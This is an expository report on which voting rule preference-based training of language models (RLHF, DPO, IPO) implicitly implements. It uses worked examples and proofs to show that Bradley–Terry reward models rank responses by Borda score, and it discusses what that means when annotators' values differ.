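# Which Voting Rule Preference-Based AI Training Implicitly Implements

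## How training on comparisons turns many judgments into one ranking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of a language model's outputs to shape its behaviour. The developer shows people two or more responses to the same request, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model to produce more responses like it. The method suits goals that nobody can write down precisely, such as a helpful tone or a sensible refusal, because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can specify one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one of several kinds of "post-training", the training that follows a model's initial training to predict text. Developers also train on example answers, and on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Judgments about tone or politics come from people, who disagree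 with one another.

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many individuals' preferences into one collective decision, and voting rules are its best-known subject. A training objective that combines conflicting judgments into one ranking of responses acts as a voting rule, even if its designers didn't think of it that way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) makes the general point that loss functions, the formulas that training minimises, act as implicit aggregation rules. The rule varies with the objective, and identifying it is a mathematical question.

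### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the developers tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts (the text a user sends), the developers then sampled several responses from their models and asked a contractor to rank them, four to nine at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons.

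In this report, a *response* is one possible output for a prompt, and an *annotator* is whoever supplies the comparisons between responses. The annotator is usually a person, but in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a second language model compares two responses using written principles, and its choices are used as training data in the same way. A *reward model* is a function, fitted to the comparisons, that gives each response a single number. The *policy* is the language model itself, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

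To fit a reward model, developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. Almost all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

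Here σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores d into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of about 0.4 gives 60%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that the contractors' example answers scored zero on average.

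Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator in fact made. If the preferred response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. At equal scores it is 0.69, and if the preferred response trails by 2 it is 2.13. The developer adds up the loss over all comparisons and adjusts the reward model until the total stops falling.

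In the last stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards those with high scores. Left alone, this process would exploit every flaw in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as

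average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how hard the training pushes. When training reaches the exact optimum, each response ends up with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(β·r). With β = 2, a response that scores one point above a rival gains a factor of about 7.4 on it. A small gap in the scores can therefore become a large gap in behaviour.

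Direct Preference Optimization, from 2023, skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself. It still combines many judgments into one ranking, because that happens in the loss.

### Why one score forces a compromise

Suppose five annotators rank three responses, A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

Three of the five annotators prefer A to B, and the same three prefer A to C, so A wins each of those comparisons 60% of the time. All five prefer B to C. No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these shares. A 60% win rate requires a lead of 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40, so A must lead both B and C by 0.405. B and C then have the same score, and the model predicts an even split on a pair where all five annotators agree.

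No set of scores fits all the shares, so the fitting procedure returns one that balances errors on some pairs against errors on others. The way it balances them is the aggregation rule. The loss does not describe that rule in terms a voter would recognise. It also does not identify the annotators, because each comparison enters only as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

The conflict is harder to see in real data than in the example. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so the developers seldom saw two people disagree about the same pair. The reward model was still trained on conflicting judgments, because different contractors judged similar pairs differently.

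### Noise or real differences of value

Annotators often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. There are two ways to interpret this disagreement, and they imply different purposes for the aggregation rule.

On the noise reading, every pair has a right answer, and annotators sometimes miss it through haste, fatigue or misreading. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods make this assumption when they treat human choices as reflecting one true reward function with some error. A voting rule is then a way to estimate the right answers from votes. Some rules may need fewer votes than others to recover them, and statisticians can work out which rules these are.

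On the values reading, the two annotators in the example who put A last want something different from a response, perhaps because A takes a political side or jokes about their religion. They are not making a mistake, and there is no hidden correct ranking to recover. The rule determines whose preference gives way and by how much, and choosing a rule is an ethical choice only on this reading. *Aggregation*, a chapter of Truong, Haupt and Koyejo's Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, calls the choice a value judgment because the same votes give different winners under different rules.

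Some evidence suggests that disagreement between labellers is random error. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that when OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise text, contractors matched the researchers' own choices 72% of the time. Taking the most common of three contractors' labels raised this to 77%. Averaging should help in this way if the errors are random, and a rough calculation fits the figures fairly well. Suppose each pair of summaries has a right answer, which a contractor finds 83% of the time and a researcher 84%, all independently. Two contractors would then agree on 72% of pairs, which is the measured figure, and a majority of three contractors would match a researcher on about 79%.

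But the calculation would give the same numbers if there were no right answer and, on each pair, 83% of contractors and 84% of researchers shared one taste while the rest had the opposite taste. Agreement rates alone therefore cannot separate noise from differences in values. Doing so would require following the same annotators over many pairs to see whether the same people keep dissenting on the same kinds of question.

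Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the held-out group, so the groups did not have sharply different tastes. But OpenAI had selected these contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, and most lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, so the result is weak evidence about a billion users. Before InstructGPT, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had noticed that their comparisons lacked an unambiguous ground truth, and that careful annotators with the same understanding of the task still disagreed.

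Most preference data presumably contain both kinds of disagreement, in proportions that vary with the prompt. Two people who disagree about which summary of a news story is more accurate can often settle it by rereading the story, but rereading will not help if they disagree about whether a chatbot should defend a strike. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that nobody can train a system to match everyone's preferences at once. They suggested that for text that mainly affects a minority group, that group's annotators might deserve more weight than an average gives them.

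### Voting rules and the properties people ask of them

A voting rule combines voters' preferences over a set of candidates into a collective result, either just a winner or a full ranking. A reward model gives every response a score, so the natural comparison is with rules that return a ranking, with annotators as the voters and responses as the candidates.

The rule of Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, rewards wide acceptance. On a ballot with three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none, and the totals give the ranking. In terms of pairs, a candidate's Borda score is the share of voters who prefer it to a given rival, averaged over all rivals. Adding the shares instead of averaging them gives the same order. Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats by a majority, however narrow.

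Here are both rules on the running example. Each row shows how often a response beats each of the others.

| Response | against A | against B | against C | Borda sum | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

On the same ballots, Borda's rule puts B first and Copeland's puts A first. Borda's rule counts the size of B's victory over C, which more than makes up for B's narrow loss to A. Copeland's rule counts a 60% majority and a 100% majority alike, as one win each.

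Both results are calculated correctly, so we need another way to judge the rules. Social choice theorists use *axioms*, which are properties a reasonable rule should have. Four of them matter here.

- Unanimity, also called Pareto efficiency: if every annotator prefers one response to another, the result ranks it above the other.
- Majority consistency: if more than half of the annotators put the same response first, it wins.
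- Condorcet consistency: if some response beats every rival by majority, it wins. Such a response is a *Condorcet winner*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and critic.
- Pairwise-majority consistency: if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the result is that ranking.

A response that most annotators rank first also beats each rival by majority, so any rule that satisfies Condorcet consistency also satisfies majority consistency. Pairwise-majority consistency concerns the whole ranking, including the order among the losers, and applies only when the majority preferences form a ranking. They don't in a Condorcet cycle, where one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

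In the running example, the majority preferences are consistent and give the order A, B, C, and three of the five annotators rank A first. Copeland's rule returns that order. Borda's rule returns B, A, C, which violates three of the four axioms. It still satisfies unanimity because it ranks B above C, as every annotator does. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) notes that Borda's rule always satisfies unanimity but can fail pairwise-majority consistency.

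Borda's rule may still be the better choice for some purposes. Two of the five annotators rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. Someone who wants a chatbot's answer to be tolerable to as many people as possible may well prefer B, and would then reject majority consistency as a requirement. The axioms make this disagreement precise but don't settle it. The choice of rule does matter, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry procedure ranks responses as Borda's rule does when it can assign any score to each response.

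### The call to treat alignment as social choice

Between late 2023 and the spring of 2024, several position papers urged AI developers to take up this theory. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) started from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that, with three or more candidates, a rule that always returns a consistent ranking and respects unanimity must either let a single voter dictate the result or violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence requires that the collective order of A and B depend only on how people rank A against B. Borda's rule has no dictator, but it violates independence. If C is deleted from the running example, A beats B by three votes to two under Borda's rule as well, although C was never in contention.

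Mishra also used a theorem of Amartya Sen, which shows that no rule can respect unanimous preferences in every possible case and also let even two people each decide one private matter alone. Mishra concluded that RLHF cannot align one model with everybody, and recommended models for narrower groups. Mishra also asked developers to publish their voting rules in their model documentation, and noted that OpenAI's documentation did not report one.

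The disclosure request holds up better than the impossibility claim. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all of his conditions together, but not that every rule is arbitrary or that none is better than another for a given purpose. Conitzer and colleagues take the more usual approach of relaxing independence and choosing among the many rules that remain. Their example with 23 voters shows that this choice can decide the winner: four voters rank A, B, C; four rank A, C, B; nine rank B, C, A; four rank C, A, B; and two rank C, B, A. Borda's rule elects C. Instant runoff, which removes the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle of majority preferences at its narrowest majority, elects B.

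They propose moving the aggregation out of the loss and making it explicit. A jury of annotators would rank the same responses, an openly chosen voting rule would merge the rankings, and the developer would then fit a reward model to the result. They also suggest that written principles can act as voters, which brings Constitutional AI under the same analysis. As Ge, Halpern and colleagues remarked, the papers of this period argued for an approach but proved little about it; the theorems came from other work. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) still describes RLHF as largely sidestepping the question that motivated the earlier papers, how to reconcile people's divergent preferences.

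In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) supported applying the theory but warned against carrying it over unchanged. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates that each voter can rank in full, whereas a language model has endless possible responses. Each annotator sees only a handful of them, nobody controls which annotators see which responses, and the reward model must score responses that no annotator has read. Dai and Fleisig therefore divided the task into aggregation, which combines conflicting judgments about the responses people compared, and generalisation, which extends the result to all other responses. They argued that RLHF research had worked almost entirely on generalisation.

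They doubt that every axiom can be applied to reward models. Majority consistency is about which response wins, and a reward model doesn't pick a single winner. This doubt seems only partly right, because training pushes the policy towards whichever response scores highest, so it still matters which one comes top. They restate other axioms to cover unseen responses and a whole population of annotators. Their version of Condorcet consistency depends on whether annotators score A above B on average, which can differ from whether most of them prefer A. If two annotators favour A by one point each and a third favours B by three, most annotators prefer A, but B has the higher average score.

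## Bradley–Terry reward models rank responses by Borda score

In the running example, three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, and no Bradley–Terry scores can match all their choices. Training still returns scores, and if the reward model can give each response any score independently of the others, those scores rank the responses in the same order as Borda's rule. The proof needs only a little calculus.

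### The theorem and its proof

Consider one prompt. Let q(y) be the probability that the developer's sampling procedure picks response y, and suppose that every comparison pairs two responses picked independently in this way. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly sampled rival:

Borda(y) = Σ_z q(z) · P(y, z)

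If the procedure picks the same response twice, the comparison counts as a tie, so P(y, y) = ½. With an unlimited number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss for this prompt becomes

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z q(y) · q(z) · P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

In Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem, if finite scores r minimise this loss, then r(y) > r(z) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(z).

To prove it, change one score, r(y), and hold the others still. Look first at the comparisons between y and a single rival z, and write d for r(y) − r(z). When y wins, the loss contains −log σ(d), whose slope with respect to r(y) is −(1 − σ(d)). When y loses, the loss contains −log σ(−d), whose slope is σ(d). Since y wins a share P(y, z) of these comparisons and loses the rest, the average slope is

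−P(y, z) · (1 − σ(d)) + (1 − P(y, z)) · σ(d) = σ(d) − P(y, z)

This is y's predicted win rate against z minus its actual win rate. Adding up over all rivals gives

∂L/∂r(y) = q(y) · Σ_z q(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]

At a minimum this slope is zero for every response. Any response that the developer samples at all has q(y) above zero, so the sum itself must be zero, which means that

Σ_z q(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z q(z) · P(y, z) = Borda(y)

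The left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y. The model therefore gets the average win rate of every response exactly right, even if it is wrong about every individual pair.

Let f(t) = Σ_z q(z) · σ(t − r(z)), the predicted win rate of a response with reward t. Because the logistic function σ is strictly increasing, f is too. The previous equation becomes f(r(y)) = Borda(y), with the same f for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

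### The fitted scores in the running example

Suppose that the five annotators compare each pair equally often, and fix the score of C at 0. The predicted wins of A must add up to its actual 1.2 (60% against B and 60% against C), and those of C to its actual 0.4:

σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A)) = 1.2

σ(−r(A)) + σ(−r(B)) = 0.4

The solution is r(A) ≈ 1.24 and r(B) ≈ 1.55, so B comes first, as it does under Borda's rule.

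| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. Each prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, and the errors cancel for each response. For example, the model underestimates the share of annotators who prefer A to B and overestimates the share who prefer A to C by the same amount.

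The fitted scores rank B above A, against the majority preference, but this reduces the loss only slightly. If A and B must have equal scores, the best fit gives each 1.39, with a total loss over the three pairs of 1.694, compared with 1.679 for the fitted scores. Any scores that rank A above B have a loss higher than 1.694.

The result depends on the logistic function, because the terms in the proof cancel only if the slope of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d). The older Thurstone–Mosteller model replaces σ with the normal cumulative distribution. The terms then do not cancel, so its ranking can differ from Borda's, although its fit is usually very similar to Bradley–Terry's.

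Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed in 1963 that the logistic form follows from a single requirement, that the win totals contain all the information in the data about the competitors' strengths. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains the argument. If K beat L, L beat M and M beat K, reversing all three results leaves every competitor with the same number of wins, so a model that uses only win totals must estimate the same strengths from both records. Bradley–Terry is such a model, which is why it cannot represent a Condorcet cycle.

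### From chess tournaments to reward models

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician better known for his axioms of set theory, published the model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Zermelo also gave an algorithm for fitting it, which works with the strengths s = e^r. Each pass replaces the strength of a competitor by

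wins of y / Σ_z [n(y, z) / (s(y) + s(z))]

where n(y, z) is the number of games between y and z. In the running example, set each n to 1, treat the shares as wins and start with every strength at 1. The first pass gives 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, which are the Borda sums. Further passes bring the strengths to the ratio 3.46 : 4.69 : 1, and the logarithms of these numbers are the scores above.

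L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that this procedure converges to the best fit whenever a finite one exists, according to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000). *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) adds that it does so from any positive starting point and that the loss falls at every iteration. A faster algorithm in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) reaches the same solution. The Borda order therefore comes from the loss, not from the method used to minimise it.

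The result that a fitted Bradley–Terry model's predicted win rates equal the actual ones appears in the work of Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Ford. Henry Daniels restated it in 1969, and Thomas Jech did so in 1983. According to Halpern and colleagues, all of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Under that assumption, it is unsurprising that the model ranks by Borda score, because a stronger chess player wins more often. Jech claimed to have found the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues call a little bold.

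The theorem is more informative when the assumption is false, as in the running example. The proof still works in that case because it uses the actual shares P(y, z) and doesn't assume they follow the model.

Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues with the statement closest to the modern result, in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), noting that Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal had explored similar results in 2014. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity. They proved that Bradley–Terry training uses Borda's rule to combine choices made in different hidden contexts.

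### What the result depends on

The proof changes one response's score while holding the others fixed, so it assumes that scores can vary independently. Real reward models are neural networks that compute all their scores from shared parameters, so raising one score usually changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues showed that a linear reward model can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second.

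The loss must also reach its minimum at finite scores. Ford showed that this happens exactly when, for every split of the responses into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other. The running example satisfies this condition because two annotators prefer C to A. Without those two, the remaining three would all rank the responses A, B, C, and training could always reduce the loss by widening the gaps between the scores. Butler and Whelan show how to find the pairs whose fitted probability goes to 0 or 1 by tracing chains of wins from one competitor to another.

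This condition fails easily in practice. The InstructGPT developers had one contractor rank several responses to a prompt, and the top response in a single ranking never loses a comparison. If each response's score could vary freely, no finite scores would minimize the loss on such a ranking. Real training stops early, and the model's shared parameters limit how far apart the scores can get.

A penalty on large scores also solves the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues add λ/2 times the sum of squared scores to the loss, which adds λ · r(y) to the slope for y. If the developer samples all pairs equally often, the scores still follow the Borda order, whatever the size of λ. In the running example, adding 0.05 times the sum of squared scores to the loss over the three pairs shrinks A's lead over C from 1.24 to 1.04 and B's from 1.55 to 1.29.

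The size of the penalty does matter if the developer samples some responses more often than others. The comparisons affect a response's score in proportion to q(y), while the penalty's effect depends only on the size of the score. The penalty therefore shrinks the scores of rare responses most, so a rare response with a high Borda score can rank below a common one with a lower Borda score. A sufficiently small penalty avoids this.

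The last condition is that the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from one distribution. Without it, the fitted model still matches each response's total wins in its comparisons, but different responses have faced different opponents. Adjusting for opponents' strength is useful in chess, but it can make the ranking badly wrong when annotators have conflicting preferences.

Suppose that three annotators rank four responses. The first ranks them Z, Y, W, X, the second Y, W, X, Z, and the third W, X, Z, Y. All three prefer W to X, but the developer collects comparisons only between W and Y, between Y and Z, and between Z and X. Two of the three annotators prefer Y to W, two prefer Z to Y, and two prefer X to Z. The model can fit all three results perfectly by scoring the preferred response in each pair 0.69 higher, the natural logarithm of 2. This puts X above W by 2.08,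 so the model predicts an 89% preference for X over W, which no annotator holds. Giving each response its own free score therefore does not guarantee that the model respects a unanimous preference. If the developer had compared all six pairs equally often, W would have scored above X.

### The ranking depends on which rivals the developer sampled

In an election, a candidate's Borda score depends only on the ballots. For a reward model, the score also depends on q, the mix of responses that the developer sampled. In the running example, the difference between the top two responses is

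Borda(A) − Borda(B) = 0.1 · q(A) + 0.1 · q(B) − 0.4 · q(C)

The three sampling probabilities add up to 1, so B ranks above A if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and below A if C makes up less. If the developer samples A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time, the Borda scores are 0.555 for A, 0.505 for B and 0.23 for C. A now wins, although the five annotators' preferences have not changed.

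C determines whether A or B ranks higher, even though every annotator prefers B to C. Only 60% prefer A to C, so the more often C appears in the comparisons, the more B's Borda score rises relative to A's. A developer who samples from a model that often produces C will therefore get a different ranking from one whose model rarely does. Adding near-copies of C to the sample also raises B relative to A.

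If the theorem's conditions hold, these changes cannot reverse a unanimous preference. If every annotator prefers B to C, then any annotator who prefers C to some third response also prefers B to it. B therefore wins at least as often as C against every other response, and more often than C when the two are compared with each other. This gives B a higher Borda score for any mix that includes both.

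### The axioms that Bradley–Terry satisfies and fails

Researchers used pooled Bradley–Terry scores to make collective decisions before anyone applied social choice theory to chatbots. Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked online workers which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant, fitted one model to all the answers, and used the scores to set priorities in an algorithm for matching donors with patients. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) described this case in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* and asked which voting axioms such a procedure satisfies. Their results cover a large family of models that includes Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller. The results all assume that each alternative's score can vary freely, but they allow the number of comparisons to differ from pair to pair.

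They found that the fitted scores respect a form of unanimity. If A wins most of its comparisons with B, and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other response, then A's score is at least as high as B's. If it were lower, swapping the two scores would make the data more probable, so the scores could not have been the best fit. This condition also explains the failure with W and X above, which never faced the same rival.

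The fitted scores are also monotonic, meaning that an additional win for A over B can only raise A and lower B relative to every other response. Noothigattu and colleagues interpret this as an incentive to take part, because an annotator's answer can only move the scores of the two compared responses in the intended direction.

Bradley–Terry can violate pairwise-majority consistency. In their example, A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The majorities give the ranking A, B, C, but the Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for A, 0.316 for B and −1.256 for C, so B comes first. When they varied only the number of wins for B over C, the order of A and B flipped at about four. Under Bradley–Terry, A and B tie at exactly four wins, when each pair has five comparisons and both have a Borda sum of 1.2.

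The running example has equal numbers of comparisons and fails in the same way, so the unequal numbers in this example do not cause the failure. Noothigattu and colleagues also measured how often this failure happens. They took three responses with majorities for A over B, A over C and B over C, and drew the three winning shares at random between 50% and 100%. The Bradley–Terry ranking differed from the majority ranking in 16.6% of cases, and the Thurstone–Mosteller ranking differed in 17.8%.

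For Borda's rule the figure is exactly one in six, or 16.7%, as expected from the theorem. If a margin is how far the winning share exceeds 50%, Borda's rule puts B above A when B's margin over C is greater than the sum of A's margin over C and twice A's margin over B. That happens in a twelfth of cases, and in another twelfth C overtakes B for the corresponding reason. These frequencies are for randomly drawn shares and are not estimates for real annotators.

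The last axiom they examined is separability, which requires that if two datasets both rank A above C, the combined dataset does too. Bradley–Terry can violate it. Suppose A beats C by 6 to 4 in each of two datasets, while C beats B by 100 to 1 in the first and B beats A by 100 to 1 in the second. Fitted separately, each dataset gives A a score 0.41 higher than C's. Fitted together, they give C a score about 3.9 higher than A's, because the two lopsided results form a chain from C through B to A that outweighs the narrow majority for A. A developer who merges comparisons from two labelling teams can therefore reverse a judgment that both teams shared.

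This reversal can occur only if the two datasets sample pairs differently. If both sample pairs from the same distribution, the win shares in the combined data are weighted averages of the win shares in each dataset, and so are the Borda scores. A response that scores higher than another in both datasets therefore also scores higher in the combined data.

### From scores to behaviour

Users see the policy's responses and never the scores, so the effect of the rule also depends on the last stage of training. That stage maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the divergence from the starting model. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of giving response y and π₀(y) for the starting model's. Adding a little probability to y changes the objective at the rate

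r(y) − (1/β) · [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1]

At the optimum this rate is the same for every response, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the result. It follows that log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals β · r(y) plus a constant, and so

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(β·r(y))

Training therefore multiplies the starting probabilities of the responses with the highest Borda scores by the largest factor. In the running example, if the starting model gives A, B and C a third of the time each, β = 1 produces a policy that gives A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. With β = 5, the policy gives B about 82% of the time, A 18% and C almost never.

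The Borda order determines which responses gain the most relative to the starting model, but not necessarily which end up most likely. Suppose the scores are unchanged but the starting model gives A 70%, B 20% and C 10%. With β = 1, the policy gives A 70% of the time and B 27%. B overtakes A once β passes about 4.1, and reaches 57% at β = 5. At low β, A, the majority's favourite, remains the most likely response because the starting model already produced it so often.

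Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) object to this dependence in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. Using the same five ballots, they compute Borda scores of 6 for the colour blue, 7 for red and 2 for green. With a negligible penalty, RLHF would make the model answer red almost every time, although three of the five people put blue first. With a larger penalty, the result lies between red and the habits of a pretrained model that is not guaranteed to be aligned, which they count as a further concern about RLHF. Keeping some of the starting model's variety can still be useful, but the penalty adds no information about what the annotators prefer.

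Training also changes the mix of rivals if the developer repeats the process. After one round with β = 1 and a uniform start, C makes up 11% of the policy's responses, which is below the one-fifth threshold. If the developer collects new comparisons from this policy and fits a new reward model to them alone, A will rank first. The first round favours B, even though both rounds use the same five annotators and the same loss.

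### Direct Preference Optimization fits the same scores

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = (1/β) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the Bradley–Terry loss can apply to the policy directly:

loss = −log σ( (1/β) · [log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))] )

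Rafailov and colleagues write β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β in the notation here.

The Borda theorem also holds for DPO if the policy can assign any probabilities. Any set of scores r then has a matching policy, π₀ · e^(β·r) rescaled to add up to 1, so minimising the loss over policies is the same as minimising it over free scores. The factor by which DPO multiplies a response's probability is therefore larger for responses with higher Borda scores. With a uniform π₀ and β = 1, DPO gives the running example the same policy as the two-stage method, with A at 38%, B at 51% and C at 11%.

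DPO has the same weaknesses. Its Borda scores depend on the pairs in the dataset, whichever model produced them. If all annotators prefer one response to every other, that response's implied score has no finite optimum, and its probability approaches 100% for any β. The divergence penalty enters DPO only through the formula that links scores to probabilities, so it no longer restrains the policy once the scores grow without limit. In practice, training ends before that point, and the network's shared parameters keep it from assigning probabilities freely.

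### Identity Preference Optimization uses the Borda score itself

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in 2023 to address this weakness. IPO maximizes the probability that an annotator prefers the policy's response to one from the starting model, minus τ times the divergence between the two models. "Identity" means that IPO uses this win probability unchanged, whereas Bradley–Terry training in effect converts probabilities to log-odds, which become infinite at 100%.

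For training on recorded comparisons, they replaced the logistic loss with a squared error. Writing s(y) for log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the loss for one comparison is

(s(preferred) − s(rejected) − 1/(2τ))²

Each comparison thus has a target: the preferred response should lead by 1/(2τ). Suppose a share P(y, z) of annotators prefer y to z. The target for s(y) − s(z) is then 1/(2τ) in that share of the comparisons and −1/(2τ) in the rest, and the average target is (P(y, z) − ½)/τ. Squared errors are smallest around averages, so setting the slope with respect to s(y) to zero gives

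s(y) = average of s + (Borda(y) − ½)/τ

The average runs over the sampled responses, and the Borda score again depends on the mix of rivals. This requires free scores and independently drawn pairs, as before, but a finite minimum always exists. IPO ranks responses by Borda score as Bradley–Terry does, and the gaps between its scores are also proportional to the gaps in Borda score. The resulting policy is

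π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(Borda(y)/τ)

which is the RLHF formula with the Borda score as the reward and 1/τ in place of β.

In the running example with equal sampling, the Borda scores are 0.567 for A, 0.633 for B and 0.3 for C, counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform starting model, IPO puts the log-probability of A 2.67 above that of C, and the log-probability of B 3.33 above that of C. The trained policy gives A 33% of the time, B 65% and C 2%. Like RLHF and DPO, IPO favors B over A even though a majority prefers A.

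Bradley–Terry and IPO differ most when annotators nearly agree. With only two responses, raising the majority from 90% to 99% increases the Bradley–Terry gap from 2.2 to 4.6, but the IPO gap by less than a quarter. If all five annotators ranked the responses A, B, C, DPO would push A's probability towards 100% whatever the strength of its penalty. IPO with τ = 1, starting from equal probabilities, would stop at 45% for A, 32% for B and 23% for C.

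## What Borda aggregation does when annotators differ

A response's Borda score depends on how many annotators prefer it to the alternatives, not how strongly they prefer it. This matters when a few people badly need something that everyone else finds slightly tiresome. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that builds a chatbot to help American high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of them from high-income families, which responses are more helpful. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions it less. Most users benefit slightly, while low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

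Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and 20% are low-income students. Mentioning the grant lowers each high-income customer's utility (a number for how good or bad a response is for someone) by 1 unit and raises each student's by 20. The mention raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But only 20% of customers prefer the response that contains it, so Bradley–Terry training scores that response 1.39 below the other. The scores would be the same if each student gained 2,000 units.

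Family income is the hidden context here because the reward model's input doesn't include it. Hidden context also includes factors other than differences between people. The date may influence an annotator's choice without appearing in the data, one labelling team may have instructions to judge helpfulness while another judges harmlessness, and an annotator may lose concentration.

With only two responses, Borda's rule and Copeland's rule both follow the majority, so the Pell Grant example is an objection to majority voting in general. With more than two, Borda's rule can also depart from average utility when the majority prefers the response with the highest average utility.

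### Percentiles in place of utilities

To prove this, Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case with three responses, which works out as follows for ten annotators.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for six annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for three annotators | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for one annotator | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

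A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, and the average utilities of the three options follow the same order. Borda's rule still puts B first because, as in the running example, B's 90% win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

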